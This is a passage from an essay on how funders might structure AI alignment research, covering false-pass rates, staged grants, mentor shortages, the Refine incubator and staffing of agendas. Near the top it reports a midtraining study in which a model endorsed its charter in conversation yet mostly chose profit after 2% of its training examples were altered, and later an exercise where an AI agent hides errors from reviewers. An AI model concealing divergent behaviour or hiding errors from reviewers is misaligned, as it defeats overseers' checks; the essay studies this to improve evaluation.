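In one early result, the Project's grantees challenged an approach developed by others. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined a method in which developers train a model on many documents about how it should behave before they fine-tune it on examples. Developers hope the model will absorb the principles and apply them in situations the examples don't cover.

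In one experiment, researchers used a fictional shipping business where a model chooses which crew to send on a voyage. They first used documents to teach one model to follow a charter of rules even when that cost more. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%.

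The two versions of the model looked much the same in conversation. Both knew the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so a developer who tested the method by talking to the model would have passed both. The researchers told them apart by building a situation in which the two motives led to different actions. Researchers can test rival hypotheses this way wherever they can think of such a situation and safely create it.

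Baines and colleagues caution that their training was simpler than a leading company's and that companies may use the method differently. Their result gives a funder a specific reason to doubt earlier successes, though it doesn't show that midtraining is useless. The funder also learns this with much less at risk than if the evidence had come from a more capable system.

Funding such attacks could be worth more than funding extra lines. In the first illustration, a developer choosing among fifty lines with 10% false passes has a 32% chance of picking one that works. Suppose the funder instead backs 25 lines and spends the other half of the budget on people who try to break them. If that cuts false passes to 1%, the chance rises to 62%.

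A second test may not cut false passes tenfold, because the hardest flaws to find could escape every reviewer. If two independent tests each pass 10% of the lines that don't work, a line that passes both has an 81% chance of working. But suppose 5% of the lines that don't work would pass any available test, perhaps because they fail only on very capable systems. If each test still passes 10% of the lines that don't work overall, that chance falls to 45%. Further tests couldn't raise it above 51%, even if no working line ever failed one.

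*Automated alignment is harder than you think* recommends better training for judges, structured deliberation and adversarial review, but expects them to fall short because human judgement is limited. It also considers methods that split a hard question into easier ones, such as debate between two AIs. Some of the easier questions would still need judgement, though, and existing methods don't provide a way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

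Resolution hopes theory will provide a second kind of test. Its founders argue that a proof is worth a thousand experiments, and that alternating between theory and experiment gives researchers two ways to catch false progress. Mathematical proof has the advantage that reviewers can check each step, but a valid proof doesn't show that its assumptions hold for the system a company actually builds. Resolution acknowledges that its theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof will leave some doubt that experiments could reduce.

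Attacks on a method are also easier to judge than claims that it works, because one clear failure can disprove a claim of reliability that even a thousand successes could not prove. One of Resolution's goals is to find evidence of obstacles to alignment, and it cites its freedom to publicise them as a reason for staying outside the AI companies. Such evidence would protect people only if developers responded by slowing down or changing course.

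### Paying in stages

Funders could follow the Air Force approach Nelson describes by giving many lines of research small grants and renewing the promising ones. How much money this saves depends on how well the intermediate review identifies which lines are promising.

Suppose 100 lines of research each have a 5% chance of working. Each costs £1 million for the first stage and £4 million for the second. Funding everything to the end costs £500 million and produces five working lines on average, at £100 million each. If a review after the first stage keeps 90% of the working lines and half of the others, the total cost falls to £308 million, or about £68 million per working line. But if the review keeps half of the lines at random, the cost rises to £120 million per working line, because the funder still pays for all 100 first stages but drops half of the working lines.

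Intermediate reviews can be informative even when nobody can recognise final success. A method that fails on today's models, or that nobody can get running, is usually a worse bet than before. Funders can therefore use the first stage mainly to eliminate lines of research. They risk treating survival as proof that a line works, or dropping a line because it can't yet produce experimental results.

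Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the largest recent alignment grant, which has a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power. These conditions limit the risk of giving an organisation more than it can use, but the additional money does not depend on whether any of Resolution's lines of research looks right.

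Within Resolution, a few research directors will each have substantial freedom over their own area. The founders say that all of the bets could fail and that they expect partial results in one area to fill gaps in another. Close contact between the teams may help them notice each other's mistakes. But a portfolio more than four times the size of the Alignment Project will be under one organisation's leadership and, at first, have one funder. If that leadership misjudges what counts as progress, the error could affect every area.

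### Problems with known answers

Funders can avoid some of the difficulty by paying for work on problems with measurable outcomes. Anthropic's automated researchers succeeded on such problems, but Chen and colleagues caution that their benchmarks were only proxies for misbehaviour in real use and that they did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training. Funding only measurable problems would also exclude many of the lines of research that make a portfolio varied.

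Measurable problems may be more useful for testing the reviewers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them. The errors the second team misses would show which kinds get past reviewers and how often. Another option is to give non-specialists questions that experts can already answer, then measure which review methods bring their answers closest to the experts'. A third is to have AI systems continue old research projects whose outcomes they have not seen.

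Exercises like these could replace the guesses of 10% and 1% with measured rates, at least for errors that people know how to plant or recognise. They would not measure how often reviewers miss errors that no expert has thought of. A funder could still use them to choose between review panels, which seems well worth doing before awarding tens of millions of pounds.

### Using every method that passes

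A developer may be able to combine several methods instead of picking one. With fifty lines and a 10% false-pass rate, seven lines pass on average. A developer who uses every line that passes has a 90% chance of including at least one that works, compared with 32% for picking one of them at random. The chance that any of the fifty works is 92%, so combining methods recovers nearly all of the loss from poor selection, provided that one working method is enough to keep the system safe whatever else the developer has added.

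That condition is hard to meet because one method can weaken another. If each method that passed but didn't work had an independent 10% chance of ruining the combination, the chance of success would fall from 90% to 56%. That is still much better than picking one method, but the developer would gain a lot from removing the worst methods first, which again takes judgement.

Cost and incompatibility also limit how many methods a developer can use, so it might be able to use only two or three out of seven. For example, it has to choose between an ordinary model and a Scientist AI before training begins, when it has the least evidence about how the finished system will behave.

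## Mentors and researchers spread across many lines

Every line of research needs skilled researchers. A funder can pay a hundred newcomers within months, but they learn to do research mostly from people who already do it. A shortage of mentors is therefore a reason against starting many lines at once.

### What a mentor passes on

Papers report what worked but rarely explain why the author chose that question over others, what the author tried first, or which promising results turned out to be mistakes. Newcomers learn this kind of judgement by having an experienced researcher point out what is wrong with their ideas.

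That criticism is hard to get elsewhere. Adam Shimi, who led a research team at the London AI safety company Conjecture, complained in its *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that newcomers got almost no feedback on the Alignment Forum, one of the field's main discussion sites. Their best source of feedback was other researchers, but they usually didn't know any.

Usually only the founder of a new line can teach it, and teaching takes time away from their research. Suppose each mentor can train two people at once, and trainees need three years before they can train others. A line that starts with one mentor then has three after three years, nine after six and 81 after twelve. That is fast enough if the deadline is near 2040, but if it is 2027, the line will have no mentor besides its founder before then.

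Shimi thought that people who learn the field from an established researcher absorb that researcher's view of what the problem is, which makes it hard for them to explore a very different approach later. Relying on the few existing mentors therefore limits both how many lines of research there can be and how much they differ.

### The generational argument

If Soares is right that only a later generation that has learned from earlier failures may see the paths that work, alignment could take a long time. One commenter argued that in a new field, the founders' ideas attract most of the young talent, who at first only add details. By the commenter's estimate, a younger generation takes 20 to 30 years to develop serious criticisms, and the field takes 30 to 40 years to mature. The commenter put alignment's age at 10 to 15 years, which left at least another 25, and couldn't think of a field that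 had matured faster. On that schedule, alignment would mature around 2050, later than even Erdil's median date for full automation.

Like Soares's own account, this is an impression of how sciences develop. Another participant gave the example of quantum physics, where many professors had given up on interpreting the theory while younger researchers were keen to discuss it. But the participant admitted that the example doesn't fit the schedule, since the theory is about a hundred years old.

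A generation in alignment research can also be much shorter than thirty years. According to Longterm Wiki, Johannes Treutlein worked under Evan Hubinger in the summer 2022 cohort of MATS. By 2025, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* listed both among Anthropic's safety researchers. Three years was enough for a trainee to become an established colleague, but it is less clear that it is enough for a trainee to see what is wrong with a mentor's whole approach, particularly when the two work for the same company.

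If Soares is right, today's lines are valuable mainly for what they teach the people who come next. A funder should then care about the people trained in a line as well as the line itself. When a line ends because its only researcher leaves, little remains besides the papers. Paying researchers to write up why a line failed would preserve some of what they learned at very little cost.

### Refine

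Shimi tried to create new lines of research by training people to start them. He ran Refine, an incubator at Conjecture for conceptual researchers, who work on what the alignment problem is and what a solution could look like. He thought that none of the existing approaches offered a full solution, and that hard discoveries usually come from combining what many partly mistaken attempts reveal rather than from one genius.

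Besides the lack of feedback and the influence of mentors, Shimi blamed false beliefs about what the work requires. Would-be researchers thought they had to know all the previous literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Shimi thought a few key ideas and basic mathematics were often enough. In his view, existing programmes such as MATS didn't solve the problem because they trained people to work on established agendas.

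Refine ran from August to October 2022, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Shimi selected participants first for resourcefulness, then for unusual ideas, and only then for their understanding of alignment. The programme paid them a stipend and covered their travel and housing. It had two parts:

1. For two weeks, participants studied the history and philosophy of science and discussed what makes alignment hard to study.
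2. For ten weeks, each participant developed an idea and discussed its assumptions, strengths and failings with Shimi. If they saw no way to improve it, or it had little to do with alignment, the participant wrote it up and started another. Otherwise the participant went on to the questions it had raised.

Five established researchers, including Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, agreed to judge at least some of the results. The cohort had five members, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two members already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

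In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (November 2022), Shimi scored the programme zero out of five on its goal of creating researchers with radically different agendas. Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still building one, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

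The programme had gone well by other measures. Its five participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several alignment researchers thought the group had come to understand the problem deeply. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme.

Shimi blamed recruitment for much of the failure. He had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists, who were already close to AI safety, so the applicants were alike in many ways and linguists or sociologists were unlikely to apply. He also thought he should have selected more strongly for people who wanted to start on conceptual work immediately, could cope with the strain of independent research, had their own ideas and could learn from mistakes. Each participant needed to improve on at least one of these. He wished he had begun with explicit exercises, a survey of the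 field and an early effort to find holes in participants' models of alignment.

Shimi decided not to run a second cohort partly because doing it properly would have taken more work, MATS was growing and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas, and he thought his own team's research on how to tackle alignment was more neglected. He had also come to doubt the goal of creating new researchers, because it leaves the next generation to work out what would solve alignment. He thought this could be right if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own, but he had a plan.

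It is hard to tell whether that was the better choice. In 2025 Conjecture was listed with a different agenda, "cognitive software", and *Shallow Review* identified no public technical safety work from it that year.

One cohort of five shows very little about whether incubators can work. If each participant had a 50% chance of founding a radically different line, all five would fail only 3% of the time, so Refine's success rate was probably lower than that. But if each had a 10% chance, all five would fail 59% of the time. At that rate, a programme would need 22 participants for a 90% chance of at least one new line. The five also shared a mentor, a method and a recruitment pool, so the cohort was closer to a single test of Shimi's design than to five independent tests of incubators.

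Three months is also early to judge Refine. By 2025 *Shallow Review* named one participant, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, among the people studying how structures form inside models during training, an agenda with an estimated 10 to 50 full-time researchers. Gietelink Oldenziel might well have taken up this work without Refine, but anyone judging the program in November 2022 could not have considered it.

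A later organiser's programme of up to five weeks on the hardest part of alignment also failed. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* attributes the failure to largely fixable mistakes. Recruitment wasn't the main problem this time, since the programme drew 298 applicants, about half of them with PhDs.

### Where the researchers are

*Shallow Review* estimates staff numbers for 64 agendas or groups of agendas. The largest, iterative alignment, covers companies' work to adjust their models' behaviour through training. The table compares it with some others.

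| Agenda | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | over 500 |
| Reverse-engineering the inside of models | 100–200 |
| Control (getting useful work safely from an AI that may be misaligned) | 5–50 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 |
| Heuristic explanations (predicting a network's behaviour from its mechanisms) | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions (how minds form concepts, and whether different minds share them) | 1–10 |
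| Brain-like AGI safety (learning from human social instincts) | 1–5 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment) | 3 |

Eighteen of the 64 agendas have ten people or fewer, even at the top of the estimated range. Together they have between 48 and 157 people, less than a third as many as iterative alignment. The 18 include all eight theory agendas that have a figure, which total between 14 and 73 people. The true totals are probably lower, because the same person can appear under several agendas.

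The table includes three lines whose leaders were among the five people Soares named in 2023. Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, Wentworth works on natural abstractions, and heuristic explanations continue a research bet by Paul Christiano. All three lines were still active but small in 2025.

Seven entries list only one or two people. Steve Byrnes is the only person listed under brain-like AGI safety, Abram Demski under research on AI systems that modify themselves, and Jeremy Gillen under one of the two entries on *corrigibility*, which means an AI's willingness to let people correct it. The lists are partial, so they overstate how much some lines depend on one person. Scientist AI has only two names listed but is backed by an entire nonprofit, and the work listed under Byrnes's agenda includes papers by several other people.

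How small the field looks also depends on what counts as alignment research. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post, named only a handful of groups working directly on how to align superintelligent AI, including the Alignment Research Center (ARC), parts of Google DeepMind and some individuals. One reply estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, because it included research on supervising and understanding current models. A funder who thinks today's methods will carry over to much more capable systems can treat the large agendas as well-staffed bets, but one who doubts this has far fewer mentors to draw on.

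### Are mentors scarce?

At MATS, the number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of places. In summer 2023 the programme had 461 applicants, 60 places and 15 mentors, according to Longterm Wiki. In summer 2026 it had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, which lowered the ratio from four fellows per mentor to 1.2. At the 2023 ratio, 100 mentors could supervise 400 fellows, although each fellow would get much less attention.

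Not all of these mentors work on alignment, since by autumn 2026 the programme's seven tracks also included policy, biosecurity and founding new organisations. Many mentors come from large or established groups, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, and mainly add capacity to lines of research that already have it. A newcomer may still have only one or two people to learn from on one of the small theoretical agendas, and nobody if their idea is completely new.

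MATS also produces possible future mentors. It had 527 alumni by autumn 2026, and it reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in the field. Some alumni could start new lines of research or become the second senior researcher on a small one. But if most join their mentors' organisations, there will be more researchers without much more variety in the portfolio.

### One mentor per line, or three

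Suppose a funder has 30 mentors, and each has an independent 30% chance of leaving before the deadline. If the funder assigns one mentor to each of 30 lines, 21 lines on average will still have a mentor at the deadline. If it assigns three mentors to each of ten lines, 9.7 lines on average will still have at least one, fewer than half as many.

But if a line needs two mentors to make progress, 30 lines with one mentor each make none, while an average of 7.8 of the ten larger lines still have enough mentors. The table adds a plan with 15 lines of two mentors each. It also shows the chance that at least one line succeeds, assuming that each line with enough mentors has an independent 5% chance.

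| Plan | Lines keeping at least one mentor | Lines keeping at least two | Chance of a success if one mentor is enough | Chance of a success if a line needs two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 lines of one | 21 | 0 | 66% | 0% |
| 15 lines of two | 13.7 | 7.4 | 50% | 31% |
| 10 lines of three | 9.7 | 7.8 | 39% | 33% |

A funder who puts the chance of a two-mentor threshold at 50% does best with pairs, which have a 41% chance of at least one success, compared with 36% for groups of three and 33% for single mentors. Pairs remain the best of these plans if the funder's estimate is between about 33% and 85%. Single mentors are better below that range, and groups of three are better above it.

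The case for larger groups is weaker if mentors leave together, for instance because a company hires the whole team. If all three mentors on a line stay or leave together, only seven of the ten lines survive on average, the same proportion as with one mentor per line.

I know of no study that has tested for such a threshold in alignment research, but the small agendas in *Shallow Review* are some evidence against a strict one. *Shallow Review* lists six pieces of work for the year under Byrnes's agenda and nine under the corrigibility entry that names only Gillen. Kosoy's agenda, with an estimated three full-time people, also had six, some of them by people other than the three named in its entry. So a line built around one founder can keep producing work and attract others.

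That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the compilers removed agendas from the main list if they had no public output, so lines that stalled after losing their only mentor would be missing. A steady flow of papers also doesn't show that a line is getting closer to a solution.

Demski's experience suggests that a second senior person can matter a great deal. In a passage quoted in *Shallow Review*, he describes ten years in which research partners tended to drift apart as their tastes diverged. Then a conversation with Scott Garrabrant, much like their earlier ones, suddenly affected his own research, and discussions with other colleagues began to do the same. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish how many senior people a line of research needs. But the colleagues whose criticism helped him had been exploring different directions, so a line may not need two mentors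 of its own.

Funders could gather better evidence themselves, because they know how many senior people each grantee has and when one leaves. If lines that fall from two senior people to one usually stall, while lines that always had one keep going, the problem is probably the disruption of losing someone. If both stall, it is more likely that a line needs more than one senior person to keep going.

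### Making mentors go further

One way to ease the shortage is to have each mentor serve several lines. Suppose 30 mentors each split their time between two lines, giving 30 lines two mentors each. On average, 14.7 lines keep at least two mentors, compared with 7.8 when ten lines have three full-time mentors each. This works only if a line needs two people who understand it but doesn't need both full-time. The second mentor also has to learn an unfamiliar approach well enough to criticise it.

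Refine tested a stronger version of this idea, with one generalist, Shimi, mentoring all five participants. He hoped that someone who saw both merit and problems in almost every approach could give useful feedback without passing on one school's assumptions. The arrangement also spared the few established conceptual researchers from mentoring. But Shimi later concluded that his mentoring would have been far more effective if participants had started with a deep model of alignment, because he would have spent less effort relating their ideas to the problem. A single mentor can also spread the same mistake to every project, which could have happened at Refine because all five participants discussed the same framework of Shimi's.

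Research lines can share other kinds of help more easily. *Shallow Review* describes a group of about 15 people at the company AE Studio who look for overlooked ideas and build prototypes with theorists who need engineers. Engineers can move between lines without adopting any founder's whole view of the problem. MATS also offers a residency for up to 30 people a year, and their individual plans include holding one another accountable. Peers can provide motivation and some criticism, but they are less likely than experienced researchers to know which questions have already proved to be dead ends.

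Funders can also recruit people who learned to do research elsewhere, as the Alignment Project did with economists, physicists and others. A mathematician with twenty years' experience already knows how to choose a tractable problem and check an argument. The mathematician lacks a sense of which results would matter for alignment, but teaching that should take much less of a mentor's time than teaching someone to do research. Such recruits also bring assumptions from their own fields, which may differ from those common in alignment.

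Recruiting people from varied backgrounds takes deliberate effort. Shimi noted that even PIBBSS, a fellowship that brought together a more varied group, had trouble attracting people from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. But the failed five-week programme attracted senior researchers and engineers from companies including Nvidia and Meta, so at least some experienced people are willing to apply.

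AI assistance could let one mentor support much more work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a plan in which AI agents first write code, run experiments and design evaluations, and take main responsibility for research only once they outperform people at every relevant task. Until then, a founder with a team of agents could run experiments that once needed several junior researchers, and would have fewer people to train. But junior researchers are also the people who later become mentors, and a line with one founder and fifty agents would lose its only human mentor if the founder left.

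AI systems can teach newcomers what researchers have written down, but very little has been written about a new line of research. In Anthropic's August experiment, the agents drifted towards techniques that dominated the published literature, and a newcomer who relies on similar agents for criticism may come to favour the same techniques. The founder of a line could reduce both problems by recording discarded ideas, failed experiments and conversations with colleagues, and giving the agents that record. If agents can learn from it what a student would take years to absorb, the next generation that Soares had in mind might arrive much sooner than 2050.
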